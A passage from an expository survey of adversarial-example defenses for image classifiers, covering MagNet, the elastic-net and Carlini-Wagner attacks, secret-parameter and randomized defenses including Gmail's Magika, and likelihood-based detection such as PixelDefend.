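Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested only the reconstruction-error detectors, on a wider set of attacks. The average detection rate was 78.7% on MNIST, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected 0.77% of normal images and 0.57% of images from a PGD attack that moved each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, so they were useless against that attack. They rejected every image from the one-step attack at 32 steps out of 255. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder would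 explain both results if it copies small changes along with the rest of the image. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not test the reformer, but they expect it to correct many of the images that the detectors miss. If so, MagNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends mostly on the reformer and the divergence detectors.

### The elastic-net attack

MagNet's evaluation covered attacks that limit L0, L2 or L-infinity distortion. Lu and colleagues kept the attacker just as ignorant of MagNet and used an attack that also penalizes L1 distortion. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had published this elastic-net attack in September 2017, a few weeks before the conference at which Meng and Chen presented MagNet. It adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective:

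$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

In the untargeted version, $f$ decreases until the logit of some wrong class exceeds that of the correct class by $\kappa$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The new L1 term matters most for small changes. The squared L2 penalty for changing a pixel by 0.01 is only 0.0001, so the optimizer can make tiny changes all over the image with little penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the L1 term adds 0.001, ten times as much. For a change of 0.5, the L2 penalty is 0.25 and the L1 term adds only 0.05. The L1 term therefore pushes the attack toward dropping small changes and keeping large ones.

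The L1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. When Chen and colleagues simply added it to Carlini and Wagner's optimizer, the average L1 distortion on MNIST stayed near 22 whatever the value of $\beta$. They switched to a method that takes an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks the result. If $d_i$ is the total change to pixel $i$ after the gradient step, the new change is

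$$S_\beta(d_i) = \begin{cases} d_i - \beta & \text{if } d_i > \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } |d_i| \le \beta \\ d_i + \beta & \text{if } d_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

followed by clipping to the valid pixel range. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 0.06 becomes zero, so the pixel returns to its original value, and a change of 0.5 becomes 0.4. The shrinking happens at every iteration, so a change survives only where the gradient keeps renewing it, that is, at pixels with a strong influence on the classifier's output.

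As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distortion fell from 22.6 to 13.6, while L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40. The largest change to a single pixel rose from 0.51 to 0.85, so the attack made fewer, larger changes. Chen and colleagues also found that its examples transfer better than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Examples made on an undefended MNIST network fooled a network trained with defensive distillation nearly 99% of the time, compared with 88% at best for Carlini-Wagner.

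Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset. An attack succeeded if MagNet accepted the image and the classifier still mislabeled it after the reformer processed it. On MNIST, the elastic-net attack succeeded on up to 90.2% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 10%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.8% and 52%. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the elastic-net attack's L1 term, from 0.001 to 0.1 increased its success rate on MNIST from 46.2% to 90.2% when the attack kept the candidate image with the lowest combined L1 and L2 distortion. This suggests that the L1 term explains the elastic-net attack's higher success rate.

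Hsu and colleagues measured the percentage of adversarial images that MagNet handled correctly. The table shows how the elastic-net attack with $\beta = 0.1$ compares at each confidence level.

| Confidence κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, elastic-net | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 11.7 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 91.4 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
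| 30 | 96.2 | 22.5 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 33.1 | 72.3 | 45.3 |

The dip is still there, but it is much deeper and, on MNIST, much wider. At $\kappa = 0$ the reformer still repairs most images. On CIFAR-10 the detectors eventually make up for the reformer's failures as $\kappa$ rises, and MagNet handles 90.4% of elastic-net images correctly at $\kappa = 80$. On MNIST the detectors have hardly begun to do so by $\kappa = 40$.

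An attacker who knows nothing of MagNet has no reason to pick a confidence of $\kappa = 15$, the most successful setting on MNIST, so the headline figures of 90% and 80% are the best results, chosen in hindsight. The choice matters little on MNIST, where the elastic-net attack succeeded on at least two thirds of the digits at every tested confidence from 5 to 40, but it matters more on CIFAR-10.

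In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan and colleagues (2019) compared MagNet with their own detector. They likewise found that MagNet performed poorly against the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks and better against the one-step attack and PGD.

### Stronger versions of MagNet

Lu and colleagues' MagNet was weaker than the original, so they also tried two improvements that Meng had suggested. They increased the number of filters in the autoencoders' hidden layers from 3 to 256, and for MNIST they added the two divergence detectors that the original had used only on CIFAR-10. The table gives the highest success rate of the elastic-net attack over all the settings tried.

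| Version | Accuracy on normal images | Highest elastic-net success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, divergence detectors added | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| MNIST, 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, default | 83.33% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 filters | 83.40% | 93.7% |

The divergence detectors helped most, but the attack still succeeded on more than half the digits, and the error rate on normal digits rose from 0.87% to 2.25%. The larger autoencoders made MagNet better against the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets but worse against the strongest elastic-net attacks, so testing only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have made the change look like an improvement. One possible reason is that a larger autoencoder copies normal images more accurately, which permits a lower threshold, but also reproduces an attacker's large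 changes more accurately.

Hsu and colleagues added another detector, which uses a generative model to estimate the information shared by the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction. At $\kappa = 15$ on MNIST, it raised MagNet's accuracy against the elastic-net attack from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, it never raised accuracy by more than 3.8 points against either attack.

### Why concentrated changes get through

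Lu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to its shrinkage step, which removes changes to unimportant pixels and keeps changes to important ones. They think this makes the adversarial examples sharper and more effective. That is a good explanation of why the examples transfer between classifiers, but a weaker one of why they pass MagNet, because it does not involve the autoencoder.

Their comparison also varies more than sparsity. The successful elastic-net images had about twice the L2 distortion of the successful Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST (2.80 against 1.48) and six times as much on CIFAR-10 (0.81 against 0.13). Extra distortion alone is unlikely to explain the result, because raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack also increases L2 distortion, and beyond the dip MagNet handles more of those images correctly. The paper's L1 figures cannot settle the question, because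 several of the MNIST averages are smaller than the L2 averages beside them (0.27 against 2.73, for example), and the L1 norm of a change can never be smaller than its L2 norm.

The MagNet paper's results already suggested that concentrated changes are difficult for the defense. MagNet had its worst result on MNIST and its second worst on CIFAR-10 against the L0 attack, which changes few pixels. Xu and colleagues found that rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white was effective against L2 and L-infinity attacks, because it erases moderate changes, but not against L0 attacks, whose changes are large enough to survive the rounding. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood worked much better against L0 attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy on L0 examples from 0% to over 75%.

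How MagNet's autoencoder handles a large, isolated change therefore depends on what it learned from normal images. Handwritten digits are full of abrupt steps from black to white, and an autoencoder has to reproduce them to achieve a low error. It may treat a few strongly altered pixels at the edge of a stroke as part of the stroke, in which case the reformer keeps them and the reconstruction error stays low. None of these experiments tests this conjecture directly. Lu and colleagues did rule out a simpler explanation, that the autoencoders miss L1-based attacks because they are trained to minimize squared error. Autoencoders trained to minimize absolute error still stopped the Carlini-Wagner attack and failed against the elastic-net attack.

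### Independent of which attacks

Meng and Chen argued that defenses should be "attack-independent" and presented MagNet as a first step. MagNet's training is independent of any attack, but they also conjectured, despite their caveat about weak attacks, that MagNet's accuracy would carry over to attacks they had not tried. The elastic-net result refutes this conjecture even for an attacker who does not know that MagNet exists. The original experiment established accuracy only against four attack algorithms, none of which minimized L1 distortion.

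The same attack exposed a similar limit in a different kind of defense. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on adversarial examples in which no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and held a public competition to attack it within that bound. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the bound and fooled the classifier with elastic-net examples made on other networks.

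## The gray-box argument and the attack that defeated it

The elastic-net attack got past MagNet without any knowledge of the defense. Meng and Chen had also made a claim about attackers who know almost everything about MagNet, but they conceded that an attacker who has every parameter would defeat the defense. Such an attacker can treat MagNet and the classifier as one longer network, as Gu and Rigazio had done with their autoencoder. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with the reformer in place, every example fooled the defended classifier.

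They argue that no defense can currently avoid this, because a network without adversarial examples would have to agree with people on almost every input off the manifold, and nobody knows how to build one. But this shows only that an imperfect classifier must make mistakes somewhere. A mistake on an image of static doesn't help an attacker who has to start from a given image of a 4 and change it only slightly. Only an experiment can settle whether a mistake lies close to every normal image.

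Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) ran that experiment on MNIST as a baseline for their own defense, Defense-GAN. They attacked four classifiers with the white-box Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Normal digits | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 14.1% | 3.8% |
| B | 96.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| C | 99.6% | 12.6% | 2.5% |
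| D | 99.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

Three of the four classifiers did worse with MagNet than without it, though this probably doesn't mean that MagNet does harm. The attack ran for only 100 steps with a fixed weight $c = 100$, which may be why it left some undefended classifiers with accuracy above 10%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to tell men from women and guessing would be right 50% of the time, accuracy was about 10% with MagNet and 4% to 7% with no defense.

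The version of MagNet that Samangouei and colleagues describe has only a reformer, so their figures don't cover the detectors. Its encoder compresses a 784-pixel image to 128 numbers, a bottleneck that Meng and Chen's own autoencoders lacked, but the defense still failed.

### Autoencoders as keys

If an attacker who knows the parameters always wins, the defender can try to keep them secret. Meng and Chen took this idea from cryptography, where ciphers are public and only the key is secret. A good cipher is secure because nobody can search all the possible keys. Similarly, the defender trains many autoencoders, and MagNet picks one at random for each session, test set or even input. The gray-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters but not those of the autoencoders.

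The argument that this is secure has four premises:

- The defender holds a large and varied collection of autoencoders, and MagNet picks one at random.
- The attacker cannot predict the pick.
- An adversarial example made for one autoencoder rarely fools another.
- Making an example that fools all of them is infeasible.

The defender can make the choice of autoencoder unpredictable by training enough of them and using a good random number generator. The rest of the argument depends on how neural networks behave. Even if examples made for one autoencoder rarely fool another, that only shows what happens when the attacker ignores the second one. An attacker who optimizes against both at once might have little trouble fooling them, and Meng and Chen did not test such an attacker.

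### Training the autoencoders to differ

Meng and Chen left a theoretical analysis of diversity to others and proposed a way to train for it. They train $n$ autoencoders together on the loss

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels. The first sum is the ordinary reconstruction loss. The second measures how widely the $n$ reconstructions scatter around their average. Subtracting it lowers the loss when the autoencoders disagree, and $\alpha$ sets how much.

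A little algebra shows how weak this incentive is. Let $e_i = ae_i(x) - x$ be the error of autoencoder $i$, and let $\bar{e}$ be the average of these errors. The total squared error is the scatter around the average plus $n$ times the square of the average, so, apart from a division by the number of pixels,

$$L(x) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|e_i - \bar{e}\|^2 + n\,\|\bar{e}\|^2$$

Meng and Chen used $\alpha = 0.2$, so the loss still penalizes disagreement, at 80% of the rate it would at $\alpha = 0$, and is lowest when all the autoencoders give the same best possible reconstruction. The loss would reward disagreement only if $\alpha$ were above 1. The reward would then have no limit, and the autoencoders would stop reconstructing anything.

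The loss also measures the wrong kind of disagreement. It compares reconstructions of normal images pixel by pixel, but security depends on whether the same change to an input misleads the classifier whichever autoencoder is used. Two autoencoders could differ in the brightness of every reconstruction and still let the same attack through.

### Eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10

For the test, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders of the same design, each with eight filters per hidden layer. They trained them separately for 3 epochs (passes through the training data), then together on the diversity loss for another 10. They removed the detectors because the Carlini-Wagner attack as published handles a single network. They thought it unfair to use high-confidence examples without detectors, so they set $\kappa = 0$. They chose CIFAR-10 because the attack works better there than on MNIST.

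Meng and Chen attacked each of the eight autoencoders in turn and tested the resulting examples on all eight. When MagNet used the autoencoder that the attack had targeted, accuracy was 0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. With any other autoencoder, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When MagNet picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, which is the source of the 80% gray-box result in the paper's introduction.

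MagNet classified examples made for the first autoencoder with an average accuracy of 92.7% when it used one of the other seven. A random pick selects one of those seven with probability 7/8. If accuracy on the targeted autoencoder is taken as 0%, the expected accuracy is $\frac{7}{8} \times 92.7\% = 81.1\%$, which matches the figure Meng and Chen report for the random pick. With 100 autoencoders as different from one another as these eight, the expected accuracy would have been about 92%.

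The attacker in this test held one of the defender's eight autoencoders, which is more than the gray-box setting allows. The 92.7% accuracy is closer to that setting, in which the attacker's autoencoder has the same design as MagNet's but different parameters. Examples made for one autoencoder had almost no effect when passed through another. The accuracy is higher than the 89% that the defended classifier scored on normal images, presumably because the attack started from images that the classifier labeled correctly.

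But at $\kappa = 0$ an example barely crosses the class boundary, so the experiment tested transfer with the examples least likely to transfer.

A random pick is also a poor defense against an attacker who can try again. If MagNet picks afresh for each input, an attacker who holds one of the eight autoencoders can submit the same image repeatedly until the matching one comes up. The chance of that within ten tries is

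$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} = 74\%$$

Using the same autoencoder for a whole session prevents this, since the same image then always gets the same answer. An attacker who has all eight autoencoders could still submit eight images, one made for each, and succeed by the eighth.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the general effect the Nag Factor. If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets all of $N$ tries right with probability $p^N$, while a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. The paper demonstrates the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. As the number of tries grew, its accuracy fell below that of a version that used the same noise every time.

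Enlarging the collection to 1,000 autoencoders would reduce the chance of hitting the matching one in ten tries to 1%, but it would not stop an example that works on every autoencoder.

### The attacker trains 32 autoencoders

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, November 2017) presented an attack that defeated MagNet. The attack is gray-box because the attacker trains substitutes for the defender's autoencoders and never sees the originals.

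Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders to serve as the attacker's detectors and reformers, separate from the 16 that the defender used. They worked from Meng and Chen's published code for MNIST. That code did not cover CIFAR-10, so they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 defense from the description in the MagNet paper.

Carlini and Wagner also made the attacker's substitute detectors stricter than the defender's. They set the threshold $\tau_j$ of each substitute to reject 1% of normal validation images, whereas they give the defender's limit as 0.1%. An example that scores below the substitute's lower threshold therefore has some margin against the real detector.

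The attack then searches for a single change $\delta$ that gets the image past all the substitutes:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j f\big(R_j(x+\delta)\big) + d \sum_j \max\big(0,\; D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is the output of reformer $j$ and $D_j$ is the score of detector $j$. The function $f$ is the loss from the original targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, computed on each reformed image, so the target class must lead by $\kappa$ after every reformer. The last term sums the amounts by which the scores exceed their thresholds, so it is zero when every detector accepts the image. This term removes the obstacle that led Meng and Chen to drop the detectors, because a detector's score is as easy to differentiate as a classifier's logits.

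Carlini and Wagner chose $c$ and $d$ together by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They set $\kappa = 1$, a small margin to help the examples transfer. They did not tune any of these settings and expected that tuning would reduce the distortion further. They targeted a random wrong class for each of the first 1,000 test images, which made the attack harder to carry out than the untargeted attacks that Meng and Chen had used.

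| Dataset | Defense | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the distortion needed for a successful attack by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images still changed very little. An L2 distortion of 0.45 over 3,072 color values is equivalent to changing each by about 2 steps out of 255, compared with 1.4 steps for an undefended classifier.

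The same paper broke two other defenses, including the GAN-based APE-GAN. It advised researchers who claim only gray-box security to test their defense with attacks built on a copy of it, because an attacker would do the same. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), a study of 181 image classifiers and nine transfer attacks, supports this advice. It found that attackers do better when the substitute and target models are either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on undefended models reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 points more than attacks made on defended models did. Against defended targets, attacks made on defended models did better, but only by about 5 points. Hiding whether a model is defended therefore has some value, mostly for undefended models.

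### Why one example fools them all

The attack shows that fooling the whole collection is feasible, contrary to the argument's premise. The attacker did not need access to the collection, because examples made for 32 other autoencoders also fooled the defender's. An example made for one autoencoder with $\kappa = 0$ still rarely fools another, but an attacker does not have to make such examples.

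A simplified calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose the best direction in which to change an input to fool the classifier through autoencoder $j$ is $s + u_j$, where $s$ is common to all the autoencoders and $u_j$ is specific to autoencoder $j$. Assume that all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and treat the networks as linear, so that progress toward the wrong class is the dot product of the change with $s + u_j$.

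An attacker who moves a distance $r$ along $s + u_1$ makes progress of $1.41r$ toward the class boundary through the first autoencoder and $0.71r$ through any other. An example that just reaches the boundary through the first autoencoder is only halfway there through the others, so the attack fails against them, as it did in Meng and Chen's test.

An attacker who averages the directions for 32 autoencoders mostly cancels out the parts specific to each one. The same distance then yields $1.02r$ through each of the 32 and $0.98r$ through one the attacker has never seen, a difference that a small margin covers. This attacker needs 44% more distortion than one who knows which autoencoder is in use.

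Secrecy would have worked if the common part had been small. If $s$ had been only a tenth as long as the individual parts, the attacker with 32 autoencoders would have needed about 20 times the distortion of someone who knew which autoencoder the defense used.

The common part is probably large in MagNet. The autoencoders start from random parameters, but they are all trained toward the same goal on the same data. In Alain and Bengio's formula for the ideal denoising autoencoder, the reconstruction depends only on the data density and the noise level, so better training leaves less of the initial randomness. The classifier behind the autoencoder is also always the same, and the attacker has its parameters.

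The analogy with keys breaks down because the autoencoders behave so similarly. Decrypting a message with the wrong key gives gibberish, with no hint of how close the guess was if the cipher is good, but passing an image through the wrong autoencoder still gives nearly the same image. MagNet needs this similarity because one fixed classifier has to classify the output of whichever autoencoder is randomly chosen, and normal images have to pass through all of them almost unchanged. The same similarity lets an attacker use one autoencoder in place of another.

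*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes when a defense may rely on a secret. It starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. MagNet's autoencoders are easy to replace, and the 2017 attack extracted nothing, since it never queried the defender. The secret failed because it lacked another property of a cipher key, which is that changing the secret must change how the system responds to an attacker's inputs.

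### Secret weights in Gmail's file scanner

The largest test of secret parameters so far involved Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types and send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail ran the same network. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that an attacker could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each. They then worked with Google to test how much keeping the production network secret would help.

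Retraining the same network from a different random start is the closest equivalent of MagNet's secret. It cut the success rate of attacks built on the public copy to 35% when the attacker changed 10 bytes. When the attacker trained more copies and optimized against all of them, the success rate rose with each added copy and approached that of an attack on the target itself. Varying the network's architecture slowed the attacker down, as did hiding which parts of each file the network reads. But the attacker overcame the hidden positions with up to 4,096 substitute networks, each with its own guess at those positions, and the success rate passed 90%.

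Nasr and colleagues also tested deliberate diversity, using a method called similarity unpairing. The defender trains the public network to stay accurate while its gradients point in different directions from those of the secret network. This is more direct than MagNet's diversity loss because it targets the gradient similarity that transfer attacks exploit. Unpairing lowered transfer from the public network alone, but an attacker who trained several unpaired networks recovered most of the lost success. Carlini and Wagner did not mention the diversity loss when they described their attack on MagNet, so their result did not show whether a stronger push toward diversity would have stopped it. Nasr and colleagues' result suggests that it would only have increased the number of substitute networks the attacker needed.

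### Keys that change the input

Some researchers have put the secret in an explicit key instead of the learned parameters. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into a network as polynomial functions to keep adversarial examples for one system from transferring to a system with a different key. The paper attributes persistent transfer to the difficulty of producing many sufficiently different networks at scale. It suggests that a manufacturer train its devices in several dozen families, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards do, so that breaking one family does not break the rest. It also says that an attacker who can observe one system's inputs and outputs can still build adversarial examples for that system.

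*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to transform each image into one that no longer resembles the original. Unlike MagNet's classifier, its classifier is trained on images transformed with that key. The paper reports that the defense held against attacks resembling Carlini and Wagner's, including one that used 30 guessed keys and one on a substitute model with the attacker's own key. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) extends the approach to ImageNet and gives each model its own key, in the hope that examples made for a compromised model will not transfer to the others.

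A secret key does not protect a model against attacks that work without it. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) acknowledges that earlier models with secret keys resisted white-box attacks but not black-box ones, and proposes choosing at random among several encrypted models to resist both.

Nasr and colleagues reached a similar design for Magika after their other defenses failed. Before the network reads a file, one round of AES, a standard cipher, scrambles each 16-byte block with a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 models with other keys and optimized against all of them had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put the defense into production. It does not protect against someone who obtains the key, and an attacker who can query the real system many times does better than one who relies on attacks transferring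 from other models.

Defenders can only scramble so much before the classifier loses accuracy. A single round barely affected Magika's accuracy, but more rounds reduced it significantly. Nasr and colleagues suspect that file types differ so much from each other that the network can still tell them apart after a light scrambling. They are unsure whether this would work for harder tasks, and it may not work for telling cats from dogs in photographs. The scrambling is meant to destroy the patterns that an attacker's substitute models share, but the classifier needs some of the same patterns.

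### Random choice among classifiers

Like MagNet, a defense proposed in 2020 uses random selection. It trains two or more classifiers to complement each other and chooses one at random for each input. On CIFAR-10 it appeared about 15 points more robust than a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) traced this apparent gain to the attack used to measure it.

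That attack followed the gradient of the average loss over the classifiers. Suppose that one permitted change fools the first of two classifiers and a different one fools the second. Either change succeeds half the time, but the average direction can lie between the two and fool neither, which makes the pair look more robust than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if the average accuracy does not rise. The random pair was less robust to this attack than the single classifier. They note that training for dissimilar gradients can inflate measured robustness in the same way. Carlini and Wagner's sum over 32 autoencoders worked because the autoencoders mostly agree, and attacking networks that disagree may need a different method.

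*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a second group independently broke the same defense. The paper also works out when a random choice can help and proposes a better way to train defenses that use one.

To test how much of a randomized defense's strength comes from the randomness, Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seed in three defenses. For two of them, robustness to white-box attack hardly changed. The third, which cleans its inputs with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy under attack. Alternating between only three noise patterns restored its accuracy to 88%.

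*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same distinction by splitting measured robustness into two parts that add up to the total. The first is the robustness that remains when attacker and defender face the same random choices, and the second exists only because their choices differ. In MagNet's test with eight autoencoders, the first part was 0% and the second part accounted for all 81%.

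Researchers still propose detectors that rely on a secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (October 2026) describes a detector whose only secret is a fixed string of bits that determines one set of the features it computes. The attacker in the paper's evaluation knows everything else and assumes a probability distribution over the strings the defender might have chosen. This generalizes the attack on MagNet, with guessed bits in place of retrained autoencoders. The attack's success depends on how differently the detector behaves under different strings and, because the string never changes, on how much an attacker can learn about the string from the detector's decisions.

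## Low likelihood as a sign of an adversarial input

Keeping MagNet's parameters secret failed because its autoencoders all made much the same mistakes. Another way to improve such a defense is to replace reconstruction error with a different measure of how normal an input is.

Reconstruction error is the distance between an input and its reconstruction, while likelihood is a probability, or a probability density for continuous inputs, and requires no reconstruction. The two measures can lead to different decisions about the same input. In the earlier example with two clusters of data on a line, the midpoint has zero reconstruction error, but its density is so low that a likelihood test would reject it.

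### Ranking an image by its probability

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) built a detector of this kind in *PixelDefend*. They hypothesized that adversarial examples mostly lie where normal data are improbable, and that classifiers fail there because they have had too little training on such inputs. They estimated the probabilities with PixelCNN, an autoregressive network, which they trained only on clean images. PixelCNN goes through an image row by row and computes a probability for each of the 256 possible values of each color channel in a pixel. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities of the values it contains.

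This product is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image, even an ordinary photograph, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values. A model that gave all 256 values equal probability would score 8, and a lower score means a more likely image. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a probability of $2^{-9216}$.

The likelihood of an image is the product of the probabilities of its values, so it is very sensitive to small changes. If noise makes each value 1% less probable on average, the likelihood falls by a factor of about 25 trillion, while the bits per dimension rise by only 0.0145.

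To turn the likelihood into a detector, Song and colleagues rank a new image among the $N$ training images. If $T$ is the number of training images that are no more likely than the new one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more likely than the input, then $p = 500/50{,}001$, or about 0.01. An image from the same source as the training images is equally likely to take any of the 50,001 possible ranks, so about 1% of normal images get a p-value this low. A defender who rejects every input with $p \le 0.01$ therefore has a false positive rate of about 1%, and needs no adversarial examples to choose this threshold.

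Detecting adversarial inputs by low likelihood works only if the model gives new normal images about the same probabilities as its training images. A network that had memorized the training images would give them higher probabilities than new ones, and the detector would then reject too many normal inputs. Song and colleagues checked this on the CIFAR-10 test images and found p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

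### Results on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues altered test images in five ways, changing each color value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker was oblivious to the detector and targeted only the classifier. The table shows how much the attacks damaged an undefended classifier and how well the p-values separated altered images from normal ones.

| Alteration | Classifier accuracy | Separation by p-value |
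|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – |
| Random noise | 87% | Strong |
| One-step attack | 15% | Strong |
| Iterated attack | 0% | Strong |
| DeepFool | 6% | Weaker |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | Weaker |

How well the test separates altered images from normal ones depends on the size of the change, not on how much it affects the classifier. The first three methods use most or all of the permitted 8 steps. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and their p-values differed less from those of normal images, though still clearly. Random noise was among the easiest alterations to detect, even though it barely affects the classifier. The test would therefore probably also reject harmless images from a noisy camera.

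One likely reason for the weaker results is that the test ranks an altered image's likelihood against those of all training images, not against that of its own original. A photograph with a large area of plain sky starts with a high likelihood because it is easy to predict, so its likelihood can fall a great deal and still rank above the bottom 1%.

Song and colleagues also found that changes that lower the likelihood are easy to detect with the model, but changes that raise it are not. The p-value test has the same limitation by design, because an unusually likely image gets a p-value near 1 and passes.

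An adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools the classifier and keeps the likelihood above the threshold. Song and colleagues gave two reasons why this might be difficult. When they used a standard gradient-based optimizer to raise an image's likelihood, it usually lowered it instead, because PixelCNN's gradients are so irregular. They also argued that changes that raise the likelihood have little to do with changes that mislead the classifier, because the two networks were trained separately.

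The second reason is weak. MagNet's detectors and classifier were also trained separately, and Carlini and Wagner fooled both by minimizing one sum of losses. The first reason is stronger, but the attacker doesn't need the most likely image nearby, only one that is more likely than the least likely 1% of the training set. There appears to be no published attack on the p-value test, so how it would fare against an adaptive attacker remains an open question. Later attacks on PixelDefend defeated its purification step, which uses the same model.

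### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

The p-value test assumes that normal images are likely and abnormal ones unlikely. A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network trained to map images to points that follow a Gaussian distribution, which lets it compute the exact density of any image. They trained Glow on one dataset and measured its density on another. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

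| Trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

In both cases the model assigned much higher density to images from a different dataset than to images of the kind it was trained on. The CIFAR-10 gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number is about $10^{994}$ times denser than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

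PixelCNN, the type of model in PixelDefend, and a VAE both gave the same result as Glow. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap in likelihood was present throughout training. A p-value test with such a model would give most house numbers a high p-value and accept them.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the spread of the data. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but varies less around them, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 shows why this matters. Data with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ have an average log density of

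$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

which rises as $s^2$ falls. If foreign data have a variance of 0.8 in each of 3,072 independent dimensions, their average log density exceeds that of the Gaussian's own samples by about 307. SVHN's total variance in the three color channels is between 79% and 89% of CIFAR-10's.

They derived an approximation for a simplified version of Glow in which this effect gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the network's parameters. The approximation is crude because it treats the log density as a quadratic function around the average image, but it correctly predicted which datasets would have higher likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet. It also predicts that moving pixel values toward mid-gray should raise the likelihood, and this happened for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits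 per dimension.

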